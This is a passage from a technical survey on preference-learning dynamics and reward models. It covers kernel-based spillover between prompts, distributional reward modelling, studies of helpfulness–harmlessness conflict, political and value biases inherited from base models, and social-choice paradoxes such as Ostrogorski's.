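*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) later extended the decomposition to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method whose training responses change at every iteration, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extended it to models that also take images as input. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. Over-refusal is a practical case of judgments on one set of prompts affecting answers to another. The analysis covers only the first token of each answer, because whole sequences are much harder to analyze.

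### What makes two prompts similar

The kernel is easiest to interpret when training changes only a model's last layer and each answer is a single token. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) shows that, in this case, one comparison's influence on another is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is 2 if both comparisons prefer the same token over the same alternative, −2 if they rank the same two tokens in opposite order, and 0 if they share no token. The second is the dot product of the two prompts' embeddings. A vote for "yes" over "no" on one prompt therefore raises "yes" at every prompt whose embedding has a positive dot product with that prompt's embedding.

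In practice, most prompts seem to have such embeddings. Im and Li computed Llama-2-7B's embeddings of statements that express different personality traits and opinions, taken from a dataset of personas. The average similarity between personas was high, but it fell to nearly zero once they subtracted a component that all the embeddings shared. Comparisons on unrelated topics thus affect each other mainly through this shared component. Im and Li also trained the whole model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at once. With more personas, margins grew more slowly on both training statements and new ones. The loss averages over all examples, so each persona has a smaller share in every step, which could slow margin growth even if the personas didn't conflict.

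Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 between the embeddings of different samples in two models with about 3 billion parameters. Tomihari splits the kernel into a part that compares embeddings and a part that reflects how the embeddings change in training. If no two embeddings have a negative inner product, the first part raises a token rewarded in one context more than any other token in every context. Rewarding "depends" in an answer about the necklace would then also favour "depends" in answers about the cat. Only the second part can distinguish the two prompts more finely.

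Similarity in style may also matter more than similarity in meaning. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all text written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when its content varied greatly. During supervised fine-tuning, rewordings that kept an answer's format usually stayed more likely than those that kept its meaning. If reward models behave the same way, judgments about length or tone will affect answers on other topics more readily than judgments about substance.

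Some evidence also suggests that preference comparisons affect answers to other prompts less than other training data does. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the gradient of a DPO comparison is the difference between two responses' gradients. Two answers to the same prompt often share many tokens, particularly at the start, and the contributions of those tokens cancel. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% in supervised fine-tuning.

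Sasaki and Sato then used the helpful and harmless halves of HH to test how much one kind of judgment affects the other. In the small version of GPT-2, the inner product between the update from helpfulness comparisons and the average gradient of harmlessness comparisons was 0.26 for DPO and 9.1 for supervised fine-tuning. In the medium version, the figures were 0.19 and 3.2. These differences are large, but the inner products also depend on the lengths of the gradient vectors, and DPO multiplies its vectors by a constant that fine-tuning lacks. The average can also hide large effects on individual prompts if some are positive and others negative. They used an average because calculating the effect for each comparison would have taken too much computation.

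### Ninety comparisons against ten

Training consists of many steps, and their effects add up. If $K$ stays constant and all margins start at zero, the margin at a prompt $x$ after training is

$$m(x)=\eta\sum_i A_i\,K(x,i),$$

where $i$ runs over the comparisons in the dataset and $A_i$ adds up the factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$ over all steps. The result is a kind of weighted vote, in which a comparison counts for more if it comes from a similar prompt and if the model takes long to fit it. Sasaki and Sato tracked these weights in DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of 1,000 comparisons held 12% of the total weight after one epoch and 52% after three. They also prove that a small set of hard comparisons can end up determining the direction of the update. This proof assumes that some parameter setting gets every comparison right, which is impossible if two annotators disagree about the same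 pair, but the weighted sum doesn't depend on that assumption.

An invented example shows how this vote can affect a small group of comparisons. A developer collects 90 comparisons at prompt P, of which 54 favour a direct answer and 36 a cautious one. Prompt Q gets only 10 comparisons, and all of them favour the cautious answer. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because if opinion on Q matched the 60-40 split on P, all ten would favour the cautious answer in only about one in 10,000 samples.

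Now suppose the model has a single parameter $w$, which is the direct answer's lead over the cautious one at both prompts. The loss can't distinguish the prompts, so it pools 54 direct votes with 46 cautious ones:

$$54\log(1+e^{-w})+46\log(1+e^{w}).$$

The minimum is at $w=\ln(54/46)\approx0.16$. The model predicts that 54% of people prefer the direct answer at Q, although none of those asked did. In the next step, each cautious vote has a weight of $\sigma(0.16)\approx0.54$ and each direct vote has a weight of 0.46. The discount for fitted comparisons therefore gives each vote on the losing side slightly more weight, but not enough to change the result.

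The outcome depends on how many comparisons the developer collects for each prompt. With 18 cautious votes at Q instead of 10, the two answers would tie, and with 19 the cautious answer would win at both prompts. Giving the two prompts equal total weight also reverses the result, with $w=\ln(0.3/0.7)\approx-0.85$, but the model then overrides the 60% majority at P. Reweighting only changes which prompt's majority is overridden, because one parameter can't represent different answers to P and Q.

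A prompt-specific parameter removes this restriction. Let the direct answer's lead be $w$ at P and $w+v$ at Q, and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2$ that keeps $v$ small. The fitted leads are then:

| Model | Direct answer's lead at P | Direct answer's lead at Q |
|---|---|---|
| One shared parameter | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Extra parameter for Q, $\lambda=100$ | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Extra parameter for Q, $\lambda=1$ | 0.32 | −1.50 |
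| Extra parameter for Q, no penalty | 0.41 | falls without limit |

The cautious answer wins at Q once $\lambda$ drops below about 28. So the model must be able to represent both views, and training must also let it use the extra parameter. The first gradient step shows the same thing. P's votes favour the direct answer by a net $54-36=18$, and each affects Q with similarity 1. Q's own ten votes favour the cautious answer, with similarity 1 through the shared parameter alone and similarity 2 with the extra parameter. The change in the direct answer's lead at Q is thus proportional to $18-10=8$ without the extra parameter and $18-20=-2$ with it.

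In datasets with one annotator per prompt, no prompt has 90 comparisons, so what matters is the total number of comparisons on prompts that the model treats as similar. If the network represents the choice between direct and cautious answers largely through shared parameters, a hundred questions about gifts with one vote each can likewise outweigh ten questions about medication.

The one-parameter model can't represent anyone who prefers the direct answer at P and the cautious one at Q. This limitation can't fully explain the failure, because a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference even when its model class can represent every annotator's ranking.

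### Labels with negative weights

The gradient formula implies that when two prompts have positive similarity, support for an option at the first helps that option at the second over a single training step. This need not hold for the fitted model. Kernel ridge regression, which has an exact solution, is the simplest case for seeing why.

In this method, the developer has a label $y_i$ for each judged prompt, here the share of people who prefer the direct answer minus the share who prefer the cautious one. The method looks for a function $f$ that minimises $\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$, where the last term penalises functions that are complicated according to the kernel. If $K$ is the matrix of similarities between the judged prompts and $k(x)$ lists their similarities to a new prompt $x$, the prediction is

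$$f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss behaves much like this squared error while margins are small, since $\log(1+e^{-m})\approx\tfrac18(m-2)^2+\text{constant}$ near $m=0$.

For another invented example, take two judged prompts with similarity 0.8 to each other and 1 to themselves. Let $\lambda=0.1$, and let a new prompt have similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 to them. The weights on the two labels are

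$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.8\\0.8&1.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.30&1.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer the direct answer at the second prompt, so that $y_2=0.2$. If people split evenly at the first prompt, $y_1=0$ and the prediction for the new prompt is about 0.21 in favour of the direct answer. If everyone at the first prompt instead prefers the direct answer, $y_1=1$ and the prediction drops to about −0.09. The model then recommends the cautious answer at the new prompt, even though majorities chose the direct one at both prompts with votes.

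Extending a straight line has a similar effect. If a line has height $y_1$ at position 1 and $y_2$ at position 2, its height at position 3 is $2y_2-y_1$, so raising the first point lowers the height at position 3. Judged by their similarities, the prompts in the example are arranged in much the same way, with the second between the first and the new one.

The same result follows from the training steps. At the first step from zero, the labels have positive weights proportional to 0.5 and 0.9. But extra support at the first prompt also raises the prediction at the second, because their similarity is 0.8. This leaves less error to correct at the second prompt, so its label, which has the larger effect on the new prompt, contributes less in later steps. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ shrinks in the same way. If training continues without a penalty, the weights end at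 about −0.61 and 1.39. A penalty above 0.44 keeps the first weight positive.

Social choice theorists call a rule monotonic if extra support for an option never hurts it. Kernel ridge regression meets this condition within a single prompt, because a prompt's own label always has positive weight in the prediction for that prompt. In the example, the first label's weight is 0.81. The violation occurs between prompts, which classical theory doesn't cover because it treats each election separately.

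It is debatable whether the negative weight is a defect. If the kernel correctly describes how opinions vary together across prompts, the negative weight improves the prediction, just as extrapolating a line is reasonable when the points lie on one. It is harder to defend as a voting rule, because a person who wants direct answers at the new prompt would do best to vote for the cautious answer at the first, and nobody reading the ballots could tell that a vote for an option counted against it elsewhere. The measurements on language models don't show how often negative weights occur, since they mostly report average effects or the strength of an influence, not the final weight of each comparison on each prompt.

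### How far the kernel description holds

The gradient-step formula is accurate for any differentiable network if the step is small enough. The sums and weights above also assume that the kernel $K$ stays constant throughout training, which is exactly true only in the limit of infinitely wide networks, under suitable initialisation and learning rates. In a real network, $K$ changes as the parameters do. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this point about DPO, where the similarity between two responses can shift from one step to the next.

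Fine-tuning is a favourable case for the approximation because it starts from a trained model and usually changes it only a little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks. According to Tomihari's summary, it found that fine-tuning behaves consistently with kernel predictions when the task is written as a text prompt. However, the tasks were standard supervised ones, such as topic classification, and involved no conflicting preferences. The paper also shows that the kernel depends on the training algorithm. For the early stage of training with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, it derives a formula based on the signs of the gradients. The plain inner product is therefore only a rough guide to how a judgment on one prompt changes a particular model's answers to others.

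Ren and Sutherland make a weaker assumption, requiring only that the relative influence of one example on others stay fairly stable. For handwritten digits, they computed the kernel directly and found that its overall size changed a lot, while the ranking of influences stabilized after the first few dozen epochs. Doing the same for language models required too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on the kernel's size and the average direction of the changes, both of which stayed fairly stable. This supports claims about which answers influence each other most. It gives weaker support for calculating an exact margin, and a small error in the weights can change the result of a close vote.

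Sasaki and Sato likewise caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout DPO training of large models. The largest model in their experiments has 9 billion parameters, and they measured the interference between helpfulness and harmlessness only on GPT-2. A developer can make the approximation exact by restricting training to a linear correction. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by freezing the base model and computing the correction from its gradients. $K$ then stays fixed during training for the model's linear outputs, so a developer could in principle compute how much each comparison contributed to any margin.

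## Two experiments on reward models trained on mixed preferences

The formulas for a single training step don't show what a finished reward model does with conflicting preferences, or with a subject that no annotator judged. Two experiments tested this. In the first, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons made under two different instructions. In the second, described in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones, then used them to score political opinions.

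### One model for two instructions

The comparisons in the first experiment come from HH, which the AI company Anthropic assembled from two collections. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in one collection and the more harmless answer in the other. For the harmlessness collection, they also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The two instructions conflict on such prompts, since complying with a dangerous request is, in a narrow sense, more helpful than refusing. A reward model trained on both collections doesn't receive the instruction behind each comparison, so the instruction is hidden context.

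Most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, and most in the harmlessness half were provocations. At first, models trained on both halves learned to recognise the kind of prompt and applied the matching standard to each, rather than blending the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this in an appendix, without figures. One would expect this from a network with enough prompt-specific parameters. *Constitutional AI* also reports that a chatbot trained on both kinds of comparison was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone.

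To make the instructions conflict, Siththaranjan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite instruction, so that the prompt no longer indicated which one applied. GPT-3.5 followed a version of the guidelines that Anthropic's workers had used. When it judged pairs by their original instruction, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators. The published results come from this altered dataset. They measure what happens when the prompt doesn't indicate which instruction applies, but they don't measure how often the original HH labels cause the same problem.

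The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. They trained one model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They trained the first two for two passes over their data and the combined model for one, so all three took roughly the same number of training steps.

The test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into meeting a request it should refuse. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer, one from ChatGPT and the other from Claude. The jailbreak rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher, was 52.4% for the helpfulness model, 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model, close to the midpoint of the other two. The researchers also checked how often each model agreed with the human labels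 on HH's helpfulness test set. The combined model agreed 68.2% of the time, not far below the helpfulness model's 72.6%. The harmlessness model agreed 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25% to the Borda count. A compliant answer is so much more helpful than a refusal that its score stays high even after its harmfulness lowers it. But the theorem applies only loosely here, because it assumes separate scores, and also because the test prompts were new to the model. The model's preference for some harmful answers must therefore come from comparisons on other prompts, through the shared parameters.

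The original labels might still cause trouble on jailbreak prompts. Many jailbreaks disguise a dangerous request as an ordinary one, so a model that picks its standard by how the prompt looks could apply the wrong standard. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### Learning a distribution of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the network gives each answer a range of possible scores. The range is meant to show how the score would vary with the hidden context, such as the instruction or the annotator. It does not estimate how much the model would gain from more data, so it should stay wide even with unlimited comparisons if people disagree.

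In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ for each answer $y$. The model treats a comparison as two independent draws from normal distributions, with the higher draw winning. If an annotator preferred $y$ to $y'$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a draw for the preferred answer beats a draw for the rejected one, with ties counting half.

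Comparisons can reveal an answer's spread. For example, a strong answer might beat a weak one 95% of the time, while a divisive answer beats the weak one 60% of the time and loses to the strong one 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the two 60% figures would predict that the strong answer beats the weak one only 69% of the time. The mean-and-variance model can fit all three figures. If the weak and strong answers have means of −1 and 1 and the same spread, each has a standard deviation of about 0.86, while the divisive answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.9. The comparisons reveal this wider spread because the divisive answer's results hardly depend on its opponent.

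Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option's utility equalled its number up to 0.8. Above that, a hidden coin flip made the utility either twice the number or zero. The method correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8. Standard training on the same data produced scores that closely followed the Borda count.

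For a whole dataset, they measured the effect of hidden context with

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that the text itself accounts for. In the mean-and-variance models, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The categorical models gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on the combined data is clear in both versions, but the absolute values mean little. A figure of 0.53 comes from the mixed data in one version and from a single instruction in the other, so a developer with only one dataset couldn't read off whether it contained a hidden conflict.

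The distributions can also change which answer wins. A developer can rank answers by a low quantile, the score that an answer exceeds 99% of the time, which for a normal distribution is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. The researchers called this risk-averse optimisation. An answer that one instruction favours and the other condemns should have a wide distribution and therefore a poor low quantile. These are the results for the models trained on both kinds of label:

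| Model and ranking | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did worse than the standard one when answers were ranked by their mean scores. Ranking by the quantile helped, and it reduced accuracy on helpfulness only slightly. Of the 187 pairs, the standard model preferred the harmful answer in 47, while with the quantile the mean-and-variance model did so in 38 and the categorical model in 25. The difference of nine pairs could be partly due to chance, but the difference of 22 is more convincing. Even the categorical model's rate of 13.4% is far above the harmlessness model's 3.7%.

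Ranking answers by a low quantile is itself a severe way of aggregating preferences. In the example with three answers, the divisive answer has a 1% quantile of about −9.0, while the weak one has −3.0, so the divisive answer ranks last although 60% of comparisons put it above the weak one. A developer wants this result if the other 40% come from people objecting to something dangerous. If those people merely dislike being told to buy gold, the rule nearly gives them a veto over the necklace answer.

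Using a normal distribution can also cause an answer to rank below one that everyone likes less. Suppose half the population values an answer at 1 and half at 10, and everyone values a second answer at 0. A normal distribution with the correct mean of 5.5 and standard deviation of 4.5 puts the first answer's 1% quantile at about −5, so the second answer would rank higher by that measure. The true quantile is 1, and the error comes from fitting a single wide peak to two narrow groups. A categorical distribution can represent both groups, which may be part of why it did better on the jailbreak pairs.

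### Prompts on which annotators really disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues created their disagreement by relabelling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested reward models on existing disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One set of models learned from the majority label for each pair, and the other learned from each annotator's label separately.

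Ideally, a reward model would score two answers far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they don't. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average. Training on all the labels reduced this to 67%. Both models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, so the extra labels only made the model less confident overall. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

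A three-to-one vote produces a score difference of $\ln 3$ only if the model was trained on those votes and training could adjust the scores freely. For a new pair, the model has to predict from other prompts both which answer people will like and whether they will disagree. It has only one number, the score difference, for both predictions, so a small difference can mean either that nobody cares or that people care a great deal in opposite directions.

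The researchers then tested whether a model could identify strongly divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement rating than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small score difference as a sign of disagreement. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

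The mean-and-variance method from 2023 did only a little better, scoring 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. It also poorly predicted which answer annotators preferred, with accuracies of 53% and 57%, against 65% and 68% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels. So the success on the relabelled HH data did not carry over to ordinary disagreement between annotators.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the method in two ways. They included ties and distinguished slight from strong preferences, information that the 2023 loss does not use. They also allowed the scores of two answers to be correlated during training, because an annotator who dislikes one long list will probably dislike another. The AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and accuracy returned to the level of standard models. On HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, a model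 that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65. This improves on standard training, but the model still misjudges many pairs and requires more detailed labels than plain comparisons.

Developers can use these models to find divisive prompts and handle them separately. The researchers ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge chatbots' answers, and read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, which is again the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The benchmark's judge preferred the compliant answer in all 21.

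*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the mean-and-variance model and tests it on four datasets with several annotations per comparison. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the single bell curve with score distributions that can have several peaks. It finds that human ratings often form clusters, and that its model's distributions have several peaks more often where annotators disagree more. A more basic problem is that forcing annotators to choose between two answers hides ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can show whether a split reflects lasting differences between people or annotators who would have called the two answers tied. A wide score distribution is hard to interpret until the labels can distinguish these cases.

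### Training on facts, testing on politics

Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons that had almost no subject in common with the test. Each comparison paired a correct statement with an incorrect one, and the pairs came from four sources. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to draw false answers from people and models, FEVER has claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ has school science questions, and the fourth source was a set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that the researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini write. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and trained five reward models for each combination of base model and dataset.

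For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. One pair is about whether to regulate business more or less. Most such statements are about what should happen, so they are neither true nor false, and nothing in the training data determines how they should rank.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones. The gap usually grew with model size. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned more, although they differed in training data and method as well as size.

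The lean varied by topic. In a regression on the truth-trained models' scores, left-leaning statements had their largest advantage, about 0.23 points, on labour unions. Right-leaning statements had an advantage of about 0.15 points on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes. A general learned bias towards the left does not easily explain this variation.

There are at least three ways in which such a lean could arise:

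- The comparisons themselves may favour one side, through political content or through wording that goes with both truth and political leaning.
- The comparisons may be neutral, but training on them changes the scores of political statements through shared parameters.
- The pretrained network may already associate some political statements with whatever the reward model learns to score highly.

Slanted comparisons are a realistic worry. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the Skywork preference dataset and found that some stylistic features were more common in the answers people chose than in those they rejected. Reward models trained on the data often relied on these features more heavily than human judges did. A slight imbalance in the truthfulness data could likewise produce a noticeable bias in a reward model.

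Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content or writing style in the training data explained the lean. They searched the data for political keywords, read the matches, and found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other datasets. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples on climate change. They removed this material before training, and the lean remained. To test style, they trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. If, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, this classifier should have leaned the same way as the reward models. It did so on the generated facts, where wording may well be the explanation, but its results on the other three datasets were not clearly related to the reward models' results.

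Given these checks, explicit political content is an unlikely cause, as is simple wording in three of the four datasets. The checks can't rule out subtler stylistic patterns that a three-word classifier would miss. The political statements may also be biased, since GPT-3.5 wrote all of them and may have made one side sound more like a textbook.

Neither check helps evaluate the other two explanations. Fulay and colleagues mention that a model may learn in pretraining which issues are politically charged, but they leave the source of the lean open. One informative control would be to repeat the training with the true and false labels swapped. The lean should reverse if the model learns it from the labels, whether through their content or through spillover. If it persists, something in the network produces it regardless of how the statements are labeled. Another control would be to change the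 base model while keeping the comparisons fixed. The three Pythia sizes partly provide this control, because the lean changed with size on identical comparisons, so the comparisons alone don't determine it. But the three models come from the same family, so they provide little evidence about the effect of different pretraining.

### The same comparisons on different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ran the second kind of control, though on different values. They began with ten public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3. They used 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores the models gave to possible one-word answers. They classified the words with a psychological dictionary of agency (individual achievement and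 freedom) and communion (relationships).

The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, the Gemma models' ten top-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

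The difference existed before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to the same words, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. They also calculated the reward that would turn one language model into another, using the log-ratio of probabilities that underlies direct preference optimisation. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

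Public reward models differ in many ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. With the Skywork data, about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons. The choice of collection made little difference.

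The narrowing of the gap between the two models is evidence of spillover, because training on a general collection of preferences moved their answers to a question about the greatest thing ever in opposite directions. Training raised the Gemma model's scores for words such as "choice" and lowered its score for "neighbors", while it raised the Llama model's score for "families" and lowered its score for "decision". The remaining gap is evidence for the influence of the base model, because the two runs had no other important differences.

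For some base models, even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma model did, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained at the largest amount of data. During training on Skywork, that gap seemed, if anything, to grow. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, but this may be because their developers used a method designed to preserve features of the base model.

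In social choice terms, these results mean that the comparisons don't determine the ranking. Two developers could collect identical votes, minimise the same loss and still get reward models that disagree about answers nobody judged. A classical voting rule would give both developers the same ranking, because its only input is the profile. The unanimity axiom doesn't rule out either model, because people disagree about whether love or freedom is greater, so the axiom allows both rankings.

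The effect may not extend to every kind of bias. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studied how short additions to the start of a prompt shift a reward model's preferences. Its base models differed before training but showed similar patterns afterwards, and the paper concludes that reward training introduces most of this bias. Perhaps comparisons override the base model only on traits they bear on directly, but neither paper tested that. Christian and colleagues trained only models with two or three billion parameters and scored mainly one-word answers. Their starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the inherited differences in the controlled runs may not all come from pretraining.

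Christian and colleagues note that the source of the political lean Fulay and colleagues found was an open question, and they present pretraining as the source of bias in reward models. Their evidence is good for agency and communion, but it shows only that pretraining is a credible cause of the political lean, since the two studies used different base models, training data and values. Settling whether pretraining caused the lean would require training several unrelated base models on the truthfulness datasets, including a run with the labels reversed.

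## Choosing one model for all prompts as a single vote

None of the developers in these experiments could set a score for one question and leave the rest alone, because they were training a whole model. Choosing a model means choosing a package of answers, and a majority can reject a package even if it contains the majority's answer to every prompt.

### Five annotators and three prompts

Suppose five annotators each judge three prompts, and each prompt has a cautious answer X and a direct answer Y.

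| Annotator | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Closer package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | All X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | All X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | All X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | All Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | All Y |

Y wins every prompt by three votes to two. Now suppose the model must answer either all X or all Y, and each annotator votes for the option that matches more of their views. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 each prefer X on two of the three prompts, so all X wins by three votes to two. A pooled loss with one shared parameter $w$, the lead of Y over X, counts all the labels together. There are nine for Y and six for X, so the minimum is at $w=\ln(9/6)\approx0.41$ and Y wins.

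The prompt-by-prompt vote counts people separately at each prompt. The package vote counts each person once, so annotator 4, who agrees with all Y on every prompt, has no more influence than annotator 1, who agrees with all X on just one more prompt than with all Y. The pooled loss counts labels, so annotators 4 and 5 each contribute a net three labels for Y, while the others each contribute a net one label for X. The pooled loss gives the same result as the prompt-by-prompt vote here partly because every prompt has the same number of labels.

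Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, describes the same pattern with two candidates and three political issues, and traces it to two papers from 1976. In one, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named the paradox after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned in 1902 against mixing issues in a single contest. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published a related version in the other, "On frustration of the majority by fulfillment of the majority's will". The meanings of the names have since changed. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, call it Anscombe's paradox when the package of majority positions loses to its exact opposite, as it does here, and Ostrogorski's paradox when it loses to at least one other package. These works are about elections and referendums, so treating the issues as prompts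 is only an illustration.

The reversal is uncommon when opinions are random. Kelly drew 100,000 random profiles for each combination of voters and issues, and found it in 1.5% of those with five voters and three issues. With 21 voters, the rate was 3.6% for three issues and 0.7% for seven. The table above shows the only pattern, apart from relabelling, that produces the reversal with five voters and three issues, and it accounts for 480 of the 32,768 possible profiles. Real opinions are correlated, though, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the reversal occurs among annotators.

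A rule that Baharav and colleagues attribute to Carl Wagner is more useful because a developer could check it. If the majority averages at least three quarters of people across prompts, the package of majority answers can't lose to its opposite. For the opposite to win without ties, more than half of the people must each disagree with the majority on more than half of the prompts, so more than a quarter of all labels must be minority labels. In the example, 40% of labels are minority labels.

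Allowing the model to mix X and Y doesn't settle the package vote either. A model that answers Y, X, X beats all X by three votes to two, because they differ only on the first prompt, where Y has the majority. All Y beats that model by two votes to one, with annotators 1 and 2 indifferent. But all X beats all Y, so the three models form a majority cycle. Kelly proves that whenever the reversal occurs with three issues, each of the eight possible packages loses to some other package. Baharav and colleagues prove that with many issues, even deciding whether an unbeaten package exists is computationally hard.

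People cast something like a package vote when they choose between two chatbots, although preference training includes no such vote. A developer that followed the majority on every prompt could still lose most users to a competitor. That would require users to care about all prompts equally and to judge a chatbot by how often they agree with it, which is a strong assumption.

### A model's average effect on each person

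Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also treat the whole model as the alternative, but they measure how much each person gains from it. Every query $z$ offers two answers to a prompt, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between their feature vectors. Person $n$ has a preference vector $\theta_n$ and values the first answer above the second by $\alpha_z^\top\theta_n$. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$. The impact of the model is the vector

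$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the queries that users will send. Person $n$'s average gain, compared with choosing answers by coin toss, is then $\theta_n^\top\psi(\theta)$. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every person on average.

The main theorem describes which impacts are possible. Including limits in which the parameters grow without bound, they are exactly the vectors

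$$\mathbb{E}_z[t_z\,\alpha_z],\qquad -\tfrac12\le t_z\le\tfrac12.$$

Here a developer could pick $t_z$ separately for each query, as if each had its own answer probability. A single model with shared parameters can therefore match the average effect of any such set of choices, at least in the limit. The possible impacts also form a convex set, and each person's welfare is linear in the impact, so finding the model with the highest total welfare is a linear optimisation problem.

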